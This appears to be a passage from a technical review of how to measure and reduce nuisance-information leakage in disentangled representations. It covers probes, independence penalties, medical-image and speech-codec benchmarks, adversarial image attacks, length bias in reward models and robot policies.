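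Other scores do measure this second property, but a leak may barely lower them. A method called DCI trains regressors to predict the factors and works out what share p_i of a latent number's importance belongs to each of the M factors. The number's score is

1 + Σ_i p_i log_M p_i.

If 90% of a latent number's importance is for predicting the digit and 10% is for predicting the pen, its disentanglement score is 0.53 when these are the only two factors. If there are eight more factors that it doesn't encode, the score is 0.86 with the same leak. Averaging this score with those of nine equally important latent numbers that have no leaks gives an overall score of 0.99.

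The score introduced with β-VAE can be perfect even when every latent number mixes two factors. It measures how accurately a linear classifier can identify the factor shared by pairs of images from the average differences between their codes. Carbonneau and colleagues mixed eight independent factors so that each latent number was the average of two. When images share a factor, the differences shrink in the two latent numbers that include it. Each factor affects a different pair of latent numbers, so the classifier could still identify every factor.

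The choice of score can also change which model ranks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image sets and ranked the models by each score. The rankings were often only weakly correlated, and some were inversely correlated.

All these scores require recorded factors. Liu, Thermos and colleagues, in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (2021), avoid this by scoring the distance correlation between two blocks, where lower is better. They tested the score on images of teapots, with the outline as one block and the colour as the other. The true outline and colour scored 0.17. Replacing the colour with random numbers improved the score to 0.05, because random numbers are independent of the outline.

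They therefore added a second score for how much each block helps a decoder rebuild the image, where 1 means no help. Random colours scored 0.76 and true colours 2.47. However, a random outline scored 1.41, so the measure is imprecise. Even perfect versions of both scores would miss the partial leak in the first three-bit example, because both blocks there are informative and independent of each other.

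### Attributes recovered from tweets

An adversary's score during training is also a poor measure of leakage. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. The nuisance was the tweet writer's race, gender or age. For race, they used labels that another model had inferred from location and dialect. They balanced the data so that random guessing would get either the task label or the attribute right half the time.

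Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder against an adversary, using gradient reversal, to remove an attribute. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, which suggests that the attribute was gone. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

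| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, adversary in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance, but for gender it removed less than a fifth. The remaining leaks are small on average, since an accuracy of 63.1% implies a minimum of only 0.05 bits of leaked information, but they may be larger for some authors. At least nine out of ten separately trained classifiers correctly classified some tweets that contained words or spellings typical of one dialect.

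Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had merely overfitted, removing the attributes from the training tweets but not from new ones. New classifiers could also recover the attributes from the training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so overfitting alone did not explain the remaining information. This suggests that the adversary did not adapt quickly enough to changes in the encoder during training.

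Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. With five adversaries instead of one, the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment network's representations fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries reduced the leak for some attributes but not others. No setting removed the leak in every case, and Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on an adversary's score without training a separate classifier.

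### Faces under different lights

Lopez and colleagues tested their HSIC penalty on the Extended Yale B photographs of 38 people. The task was to identify the person, and the nuisance was the direction of the light, which they sorted into five groups. They trained on 190 images, one of each person in each lighting group, and tested on the rest. They probed for the lighting group with a logistic regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

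| Model | Identity accuracy | Lighting group error, random forest | Lighting group error, logistic regression | Light direction error, linear regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain VAE | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 9° |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder (MMD penalty) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 20° |
| VAE with HSIC penalty | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 28° |

The HSIC penalty doubled the random forest's error from 0.26 to 0.52, but much of the nuisance information remained. The random forest was still right for 48% of test images and the logistic regression for 71%. Lopez and colleagues give no chance rate, but guessing would be right for 20% if the five groups are equally common. In that case, an accuracy of 71% implies that at least 0.87 of a possible 2.32 bits of information about the group remained.

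The results in the table also depend on the probe. With a random forest, the two penalties did about equally well. With logistic regression, the MMD penalty left less information about the lighting group, but with linear regression on the light's exact direction, the HSIC penalty did better. Using only the random forest would also have underestimated how much lighting information remained in all three models.

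A version that received the light's direction but had no penalty also reached an identity accuracy of 0.75, so the penalty did not cause the improvement. The result is still encouraging because the penalty removed information about the lighting without lowering accuracy.

In single-cell gene activity data, the independence penalty made little difference. Linear regression on the biology block explained 19.5% of the variance in the measurement-quality indicators for an existing model and 17.6% for the model with the penalty. Some of this information should remain because quality correlates with the biology, but the experiment cannot show how much should.

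Probe accuracy of exactly chance level is also hard to interpret. In their 2019 paper, Jaiswal and colleagues trained a two-layer network to recover the rotation of a digit from their task block. Its accuracy was 0.200 for five possible angles, which they describe as "perfect invariance". If each test digit appears at all five angles, any probe will score exactly 0.200 when the block is the same at every angle, but so will a probe that gives the same answer for every image. Probes of this kind can work, since they did find the angle in the blocks of earlier methods, with accuracies between 0.338 and 0.389. Without results from a second kind of probe, though, perfect invariance is too strong a claim.

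In the same paper, Jaiswal and colleagues tested an older adversarial method, which uses gradient reversal, on photographs of faces in four lightings and five poses. When the method was trained to remove lighting information, a probe still recovered the lighting with 99% accuracy, and when it was trained to remove pose information, a probe recovered the pose with 98% accuracy. The older method was a competitor to their own, and it might have done better with more tuning.

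### Medical images in 2026

The most complete comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Müller and Berens, which covers three image sets. In the first, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the nuisance is stroke thickness. In the second, the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and the nuisance is the patient's sex. In the third, the task is to detect deposits called drusen in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina, and the nuisance is an artificial filter that weakens a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

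In the training data, task and nuisance labels agreed in 95% of images. The encoder produced four numbers, two for each block, and each block had its own linear classifier. Müller and Berens trained every method five times, leaving out a different fifth of the training data each time. They measured leakage by predicting the nuisance label from the 30 nearest neighbours in the task block. They scored these predictions on test images in which task and nuisance were uncorrelated, so chance is 50%.

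They also measured the AUROC of the main prediction on test images with the correlation reversed. AUROC is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and a lower value means the predictor tends to rank images the wrong way round. All values in the table are percentages.

| Method | Recovered thickness | Recovered sex | Recovered filter | Reversed AUROC, digits | Reversed AUROC, X-rays | Reversed AUROC, OCT |
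| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 80 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversary | 59 | 69 | 76 | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversary, rebalancing | 55 | 61 | 65 | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 52 | 54 | 55 | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| MINE | 48 | 52 | 53 | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| MINE, rebalancing | 52 | 50 | 54 | 97 | 84 | 97 |
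| MMD | 72 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD, rebalancing | 98 | 60 | 96 | 97 | 77 | 93 |

On the chest X-rays, the probe recovered the patient's sex from the baseline's task block 85% of the time. A distance correlation penalty alone barely helped, reducing recovery only to 76% and leaving the model with an AUROC of 49% under the reversed correlation. When the factors are correlated, the penalty penalizes even the intended encoder. After rebalancing removed the correlation, the same penalty reduced recovery to 54% and raised AUROC to 85%.

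Rebalancing alone gave almost the same AUROC, 84%, but the probe still recovered sex 67% of the time. For the digits, rebalancing raised AUROC by nine points, but the probe also recovered the nuisance factor more often, 84% of the time instead of 80%. Good predictions under a reversed correlation therefore don't show that leakage is low.

The MMD penalty compares the blocks' separate distributions but does not measure their dependence. With rebalancing, recovery on the OCT scans was 96% under this penalty, worse than the baseline's 84%. The probe also detected drusen from the nuisance block 80% of the time. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, but say this needs further study.

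With distance correlation and rebalancing, the points in the task block lay close to a line, so the block effectively used one dimension instead of two. This side effect may have helped the method by leaving less room for nuisance information. Longer blocks might retain more nuisance information, because they have more room and their dependence is harder to estimate. Müller and Berens leave larger latent spaces for future work.

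Results within a few points of 50% cannot be ranked reliably. The full test set has 2,183 X-rays and the balanced part has fewer, so sampling error is at least one percentage point, and 52% is not clearly different from chance. A nearest-neighbour probe could also have missed information stored on a small scale. It is less likely to miss much in a block of two numbers than in one of several hundred, but a linear probe would have been a useful check.

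### Why MINE worked without rebalancing

MINE reduced recovery to near chance on all three image sets without rebalancing. This is surprising because blocks that accurately predict two correlated factors should not be fully independent. Müller and Berens do not explain the result.

The earlier benchmark from 2024 shows that MINE had not made the blocks independent. On images with the training correlation, Müller and colleagues found that MINE predicted the digit correctly 93.5% of the time and the thickness 99.7%. Since digit and thickness agree in 95% of these images, the two predictions must agree in at least 88%. Two balanced yes-or-no predictions that agree this often share nearly half a bit of information, and the blocks must share at least as much. MINE seems to have removed only the thickness information that the digit doesn't already imply.

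A moderate penalty on mutual information could have this effect. In the earlier 95% example, with the pen stored in z_n, removing the pen from z_t reduces the information the blocks share from 1 bit to 0.71 without making the prediction worse. Reducing it further would lose information about the digit, which is worthwhile only if the penalty's weight is high.

The same reasoning applies to distance correlation, which also falls when information about the pen is removed from z_t. But distance correlation falls almost as far if the encoder only shrinks the part of z_t that stores this information. Shrinking that part does not change mutual information, and MINE's estimator gets many extra updates in which to learn to detect the smaller signal. Neither benchmark tests this possible explanation.

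In the 2024 benchmark, the probe recovered sex from the X-rays 56.4% of the time with MINE, 75.7% with distance correlation, and 76.5% with the baseline. The encoder received as many updates with MINE as with the other methods, so more encoder training does not explain the difference. The estimator and the weight of the penalty are possible reasons.

Training with MINE is slow. In the 2026 benchmark, training on the digits took 501 minutes with MINE and three minutes with distance correlation and rebalancing, for similar leakage. On the X-rays, the times were 52 and three minutes. However, the faster method requires data that can be rebalanced.

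### Speakers in speech codes

Speech research provides independent measurements of leakage. A speech codec compresses a recording into a sequence of tokens. Some recent codecs are designed to put the words into content tokens and the voice into a separate vector, so that a program can play the same words in another voice. The content tokens correspond to the task block, and the speaker's identity is the nuisance.

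*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), a review, describes how such codecs try to remove the speaker from the content. Some alter the voice in the training recordings and rely on the narrow token stream to discard what varies. Others use gradient reversal, including FACodec, which also trains separate parts for voice, content and prosody (rhythm and intonation). But *Kanade* (2026) reports that in FACodec and another codec, TiCodec, probes found most of the speaker information in the content tokens. Consistent with this, speech converted with these codecs often did not fully take on the new voice. *Kanade* introduces a competing codec, so its comparison is not neutral.

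*SDP-Codec* (2026), which also introduces a new codec, likewise reports the lowest leakage for its own system. It found substantial speaker information in another codec, MSRCodec, mainly in the streams for prosody and for remaining detail. Systems that disguise a speaker's voice also leak speaker information. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026), a probe identified the speaker from one system's prosody features with 36.9% accuracy. Further training reduced this to 9.3%, which is still well above chance if there are a hundred or more speakers.

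The largest test involves 41,481 speakers. *21Codec* (2026) reports that a probe identified the speaker from the tokens 5.14% of the time under a new training method, down from 7.36%. Chance is 0.002%, so the probe was still right about 2,000 times as often as random guessing would be. The method also raised the word error rate of the output from 4.7% to 9.5%.

With so many speakers, a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much speaker information leaks. If all speakers are equally common, an accuracy of 5.14% implies only that the tokens carry at least half a bit of the possible 15.3 bits about the speaker. But if the tokens always narrowed the speaker down to 20 equally likely candidates, a probe would still be right only 5% of the time, even though the tokens would carry 11 bits. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to report the probe's average log-probability for the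 correct speaker, or how often that speaker is among its top 20 guesses.

Another approach is to measure how much a speaker classifier relies on the content vector. *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* (2025) gives a classifier both the content vector and a separate vector known to identify the speaker, then estimates what share of the evidence comes from the content vector. The paper treats a share of zero as perfect disentanglement. However, the share could still be zero if the content vector held an exact copy of the speaker vector, because the classifier could ignore the copy. A probe given only the content vector avoids this problem.

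Probing can also find nuisance information that is not apparent from listening to the output. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) studies codecs that separate speech from room acoustics, so that a recording can be made to sound as if it came from somewhere else. Probes found little speaker information in the room part but did find room information in the speech part, which measures of the output had not revealed. The paper attributes the difference to training, which swaps room parts between recordings of different speakers. Speaker information in the room part would therefore spoil the output, but nothing penalises room information in the speech part. The paper proposes an adversary with gradient reversal as a remedy. Given the results with tweets, a newly trained probe would be needed to check whether it had worked.

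## Does low leakage protect a predictor when the nuisance is changed on purpose?

Low leakage does not protect a predictor against deliberate changes to the nuisance, because leakage is an average over the data. It can be close to zero even if the nuisance controls the prediction for a few images. The average is a reasonable guide when the nuisance varies by accident, but a person who changes the nuisance on purpose can look for those images, and so can a training algorithm rewarded for finding them.

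### A leak on one image in a hundred

Suppose the task block holds the digit and one extra entry. The entry is 0 for 99% of images. The other 1% have a smudge in one corner, and for these the entry is 1 if the pen is thick and −1 if it is thin. Thick and thin pens are equally common, with or without a smudge. The block therefore contains one bit about the pen on 1% of images and nothing on the rest, so I(z_t; n) = 0.01 bits.

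Now suppose that the predictor names the wrong digit whenever the entry is 1 and is otherwise always right.

| How the images arise | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| As in the data | 0.5% |
| Someone redraws every digit with a thick pen | 1% |
| Someone also adds the smudge | 100% |

The leakage in the first row is only 0.01 bits, but anyone who can add the smudge, or select images that already have it, succeeds every time. Lower leakage only makes such images rarer. At 0.001 bits, the block could still reveal the pen completely on one image in a thousand.

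A low average error rate limits the damage if the new images resemble the old ones. If no kind of image becomes more than K times as common as before, the error rate grows at most K-fold, so an error rate of 0.5% can reach 100% only if K is at least 200. An accidental change of scanner may keep K well below 200, but an attacker who can submit the same kind of image repeatedly has no such limit.

Independence penalties are even less sensitive to this leak than mutual information is. HSIC depends on the square of the differences in probability, so with the equality kernel, the HSIC between the pen and the extra entry is 0.000025, 10,000 times smaller than if the entry revealed the pen on every image. In a batch of 100, the bias of the usual estimate is about 0.0001, which is larger than the HSIC itself.

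The best possible probe would recover the pen 50.5% of the time, half a percentage point better than chance. An engineer would need about 38,000 test images to shrink the usual margin of error to that half point. Sorting the probe's answers by confidence would expose the leak with far fewer images, as long as some of them have the smudge. Among 2,000 images, about 20 have it, and the probe would be right on all of them, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries.

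### A latent variable for the manipulation

One way to prepare for deliberate changes is to model them. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the causes of an image into the label Y, the causes M that someone can manipulate, such as the position of a digit, and the remaining causes Z, such as handwriting style. They count a change to an image as valid only if it comes from changing M while Y and Z stay the same. Their model, deep CAMA, is a VAE with the factorisation

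p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m).

The label Y and the manipulation M are independent in this formula, even if they were correlated in the training data. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that setting M from outside breaks its connection to Y.

On clean images, training fixes M at zero and maximises

E_q[log p(x | y, z, m = 0)] − KL(q(z | x, y, m = 0) ‖ p(z)) + log p(y),

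which is the usual VAE objective with the label added. The networks for the label and for style thus learn to explain undisturbed digits without any help from M. If manipulated images are also available, the encoder infers M from each of them, so nobody has to record what the manipulation was.

Deep CAMA takes account of the nuisance, whereas the two-block systems try to ignore it by predicting from a task block. To classify an image, Deep CAMA first infers M, then estimates for each digit how probable the image would be if that digit had caused it, and picks the digit with the highest probability. A 7 near the edge can still be a good match for "7, shifted".

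At test time, the model can also adapt to a manipulation that was not in its training data. It trains further on the original labelled data and the unlabelled test images, summing the probability of each test image over all ten digits. This updates only the networks that infer M and turn it into image features. The networks for the label and for style stay frozen, so the model cannot fit a shifted 7 by changing what it has learned about the shape of a 7.

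Zhang and colleagues trained the model on centred digits and tested it on digits shifted vertically or horizontally. Before it had trained on any shifted images, it did only slightly better than an ordinary classifier on vertical shifts, and they do not claim that such models are more robust in that case. It did much better after further training on unlabelled images with the same kind of shift, even with only 1% of the shifted images. Adapting to vertical shifts did not change its accuracy on horizontal shifts, whereas an ordinary classifier got worse on horizontal shifts when vertically shifted digits were added to its training data.

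Deep CAMA was also tested against two attacks that use the classifier's own gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit. Deep CAMA withstood both much better than an ordinary network, and adapting to the attacked images raised its accuracy by a further 20% to 40%. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, adaptation added 5% to 8%, but a strong PGD attack defeated it. Deep CAMA was also less accurate on the clean photographs, at 88.9% compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network.

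Adaptation probably protects the model less than the measured gains suggest. On the photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the attacked images before and after adapting the model. This suggests that the attacker had no chance to respond to the adapted model, as a real attacker could.

The evidence that M and Z are separate is mostly visual. With M set to zero, the decoder redraws shifted digits in the centre, which shows that it takes the position from M. Z could still hold a copy of the position that the decoder ignores. Neither the main text nor the appendices include a probe or any other test of leakage, and the training loss has no independence penalty beyond the VAE's usual pull towards an independent prior.

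Zhang and colleagues leave class-dependent manipulations to future work. This is a serious gap for deliberate changes, because an attacker can usually see the digit before deciding how to alter it. FGSM and PGD are class-dependent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both fall outside their definition of a valid manipulation.

### Compression against attacks on the background

Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, keep a predictor that reads only part of the latent vector, and they try to leave little in that part for an attacker to use. A mask assigns each latent coordinate to a salient part, which corresponds to the task block z_t, or to a non-salient part, z_n. A linear classifier reads z_t. The loss is

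L = λ_ce L_class + λ_s L_s + λ_n L_n + ρ_s HSIC(x, z_t) + ρ_n HSIC(y, z_n),

where L_class is the classification error. L_s pulls the salient coordinates of each image towards the average for its class, and L_n pulls the non-salient ones towards the average for all images.

After each pass through the data, a formula updates the mask, in effect marking a coordinate as salient if the share of its variance that lies within classes is below λ_n/λ_s. A coordinate that separates bears from zebras is therefore salient, but so is one that separates forest from savannah if bears mostly appear in forests. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate a feature from a context that always accompanies it.

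The first HSIC term limits how much the salient part depends on the image, as in the compression methods described earlier, and the second keeps the label out of the non-salient part. Neither term compares the two parts. Because there is no decoder, nothing forces the network to encode the background in z_n. The network may discard the background instead, which does not harm the predictor.

Miklautz and colleagues state a theorem that connects the first term to robustness. Let h(x) be the network's output for image x, and let δ(x) be any change to the image of size at most r. Then

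E‖h(x + δ(x)) − h(x)‖ ≤ C · r · √(k d) · HSIC(x, z_t) + o(r),

where k is the number of classes, d is the number of salient coordinates, and o(r) is negligible for small changes. The constant C depends on the range of the images, the classifier's weights, the steepness of the encoder and the kernels. (HSIC here is essentially the square root of the quantity in the loss.) The theorem assumes that images follow a normal distribution cut off at a fixed radius.

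The proof starts from Stein's lemma. For normally distributed inputs, the average slope of the output with respect to a pixel equals their covariance divided by the pixel's variance, apart from a small error due to the cut-off. HSIC limits such covariances, so it limits the average slope. But the last step of the proof relies on a limit on the average *size* of the slope, which can be much larger because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average slope. For the function x² and a standard normal x, the average slope is zero but its average size is about 1.6.

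A second problem is that the proof assumes the functions in the kernel's function space share a size limit and can approximate every continuous function, but no kernel meets both conditions. A network whose output rises and falls many times over its input range can have a tiny HSIC and still be sensitive almost everywhere. The theorem therefore motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that a low HSIC makes a network insensitive.

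Even a correct bound of this form would apply only to the average image. The attacker may choose the worst change for each image, but the images still come from the usual distribution. A corollary limits the share of images on which the output is steeper than some value, but an average slope of 0.01 could still come from a slope of 1 on 1% of images. This is the same loophole as in the smudge example.

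The experimental results are more persuasive. In one test, each image shows two digits side by side and the label is the left one. A PGD attack on the right digit reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.9% to 31.8% and H-SPLID's from 97.1% to 87.5%, so H-SPLID's salient part still responded to the right digit, though far less than the ordinary network did. The table shows accuracy in further tests, which also compare H-SPLID with weight decay, several sparsity penalties and an earlier HSIC method, among others. None of the networks was trained on attacked images, although such training is the standard defence.

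| Test | Ordinary training | Best comparison method | H-SPLID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four kinds of animal, no attack | 98.1% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Same, PGD on the background | 34.4% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| Same, AutoAttack on the background | 26.4% | 38.8% | 52.6% |
| Same, AutoAttack on the whole image | 20.9% | 29.5% | 48.8% |
| Skin lesions, surroundings partly covered | 62.9% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
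| Objects moved to random backgrounds | 51.2% | 56.4% | 59.5% |

In the third row, AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, could change only background pixels, by at most 3/255 of the brightness range (about 1%). H-SPLID was twice as accurate as the ordinary network, but the attack still made it fail on nearly half of the images. On the skin lesions, where the changes were ordinary, unoptimised image faults, the network lost only seven points.

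Some of the attacks were too weak to measure the worst case. When PGD attacked a single block of the background, the accuracy of the network with weight decay rose from 43.9% to 76.9% as the permitted change grew about tenfold. A larger limit includes every smaller change, so accuracy could not have risen if PGD had found the worst change at each limit. PGD probably missed it because it took ten steps of 0.0156, which can move a pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting value even when the limit is 1. AutoAttack is more informative, and under it H-SPLID kept 48.3% accuracy at the largest limit, compared with 29.2% for the next best method.

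The HSIC penalties account for only part of the gain. Under a background attack, accuracy was 33.8% with classification loss alone, 42.7% with the two HSIC terms added, 43.7% with the two clustering terms added instead, and 57.1% with all four added.

### Reward models and the length of an answer

The nuisance can change on purpose without an attacker when developers train a language model. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model may reward length itself, which is then a nuisance that the language model controls.

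In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). So a dependence that seems minor across a fixed set of answers can have a large effect once training pushes answers in that direction.

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. Two linear outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, read the same features, and their sum has to predict people's preferences. Training adds the penalty

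|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation within a batch. The developer then discards r_L and trains the language model on r_Q alone. The paper reports that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and gave better answers at a given length.

Zero correlation is a weak condition when the language model controls the length of its answers. Suppose training answers have 100, 200 or 300 tokens, equally often, and r_Q includes a bonus of ((length − 200)/100)². The bonus is 1, 0 and 1 respectively, so its correlation with length is zero. But an answer of 400 tokens gets a bonus of 4, and one of 1,000 tokens gets 64. *ODIN* cautions that perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve with small batches and that the reward model must also work on answers unlike its training data.

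In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do not name the nuisance in advance. Their model, CausalRM, divides the features of an answer into a causal block, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal block for attributes such as length or flattery. A decoder rebuilds the features from both blocks. A Kullback–Leibler term limits the information in the causal block, and an adversary with gradient reversal strips the non-causal block of anything that predicts preferences.

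The adversary protects the wrong block and may even do harm. If people prefer longer answers, length predicts preferences, so the adversary pushes length out of the non-causal block. Reconstruction still requires length, which must then be stored in the causal block, and only the limit on information counteracts this. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that rewards became less sensitive to length and flattery and that the resulting language models improved, so the limit may matter more than the adversary.

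If the nuisance is known and easy to measure, as answer length is, developers can also control it without separating any features. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's score on a chat-quality benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only seven tokens.

### Robots and swapped camera views

Kim and colleagues also changed the nuisance on purpose, in a robot experiment where two groups of tasks swapped camera angles. The policy with separate latents outperformed the baseline, and further comparisons show that its extra training data does not explain the advantage.

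| Policy | Success, training views | Success, swapped views | Did the other group's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Baseline with the extra data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Also predicts future video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Predicts the future task latent instead | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| Full method | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The task latent comes from an encoder trained on two kinds of pairs. One kind contains two versions of the same clip with a different viewpoint, background or camera, and their task latents must agree. The other contains different clips under the same visual conditions, and their domain latents must agree. An additional penalty joins the two latents into one vector, projects it onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. The full method also applies this penalty to a representation of the current image,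 joined with the domain latent.

Kim and colleagues state in an appendix that the penalty does not guarantee exact independence for arbitrary distributions. Their argument for the penalty assumes that the joined vector is roughly Gaussian. Even a perfect match would allow the rotated Gaussians described earlier, but the paired views of the same clip rule them out. A task latent that mixed in the viewpoint would differ between the two views. None of the comparisons removes the penalty from the encoder while keeping the pairs, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

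To test separation, Kim and colleagues compared the vectors that the policy uses to choose its actions. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.94 for the same clip under different visual conditions and 0.55 for different clips under the same conditions. The policy's input is therefore mostly stable but still changes with the nuisance. Judging whether 0.55 indicates leakage would require the similarity between clips that differ in both content and conditions.

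When the researchers swapped the learned pairings of target colour and viewpoint on a physical robot, the baseline succeeded 29.7% of the time and the full method 80.2%. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which were all absent from the encoder's training pairs, the success rates were 64.0% and 82.0%. The researchers chose all of these changes in advance and did not search for the camera position or lighting that would do the most damage, so success rates could be considerably lower in the worst case.

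The protection also came with worse performance from the training views, where the full method succeeded 66% of the time in the simulated test, compared with 82% for the baseline with the same extra data. Kim and colleagues point out that a background or viewpoint can be a useful cue in one setting and misleading in another, so a policy that ignores it everywhere may perform worse when nothing has changed.
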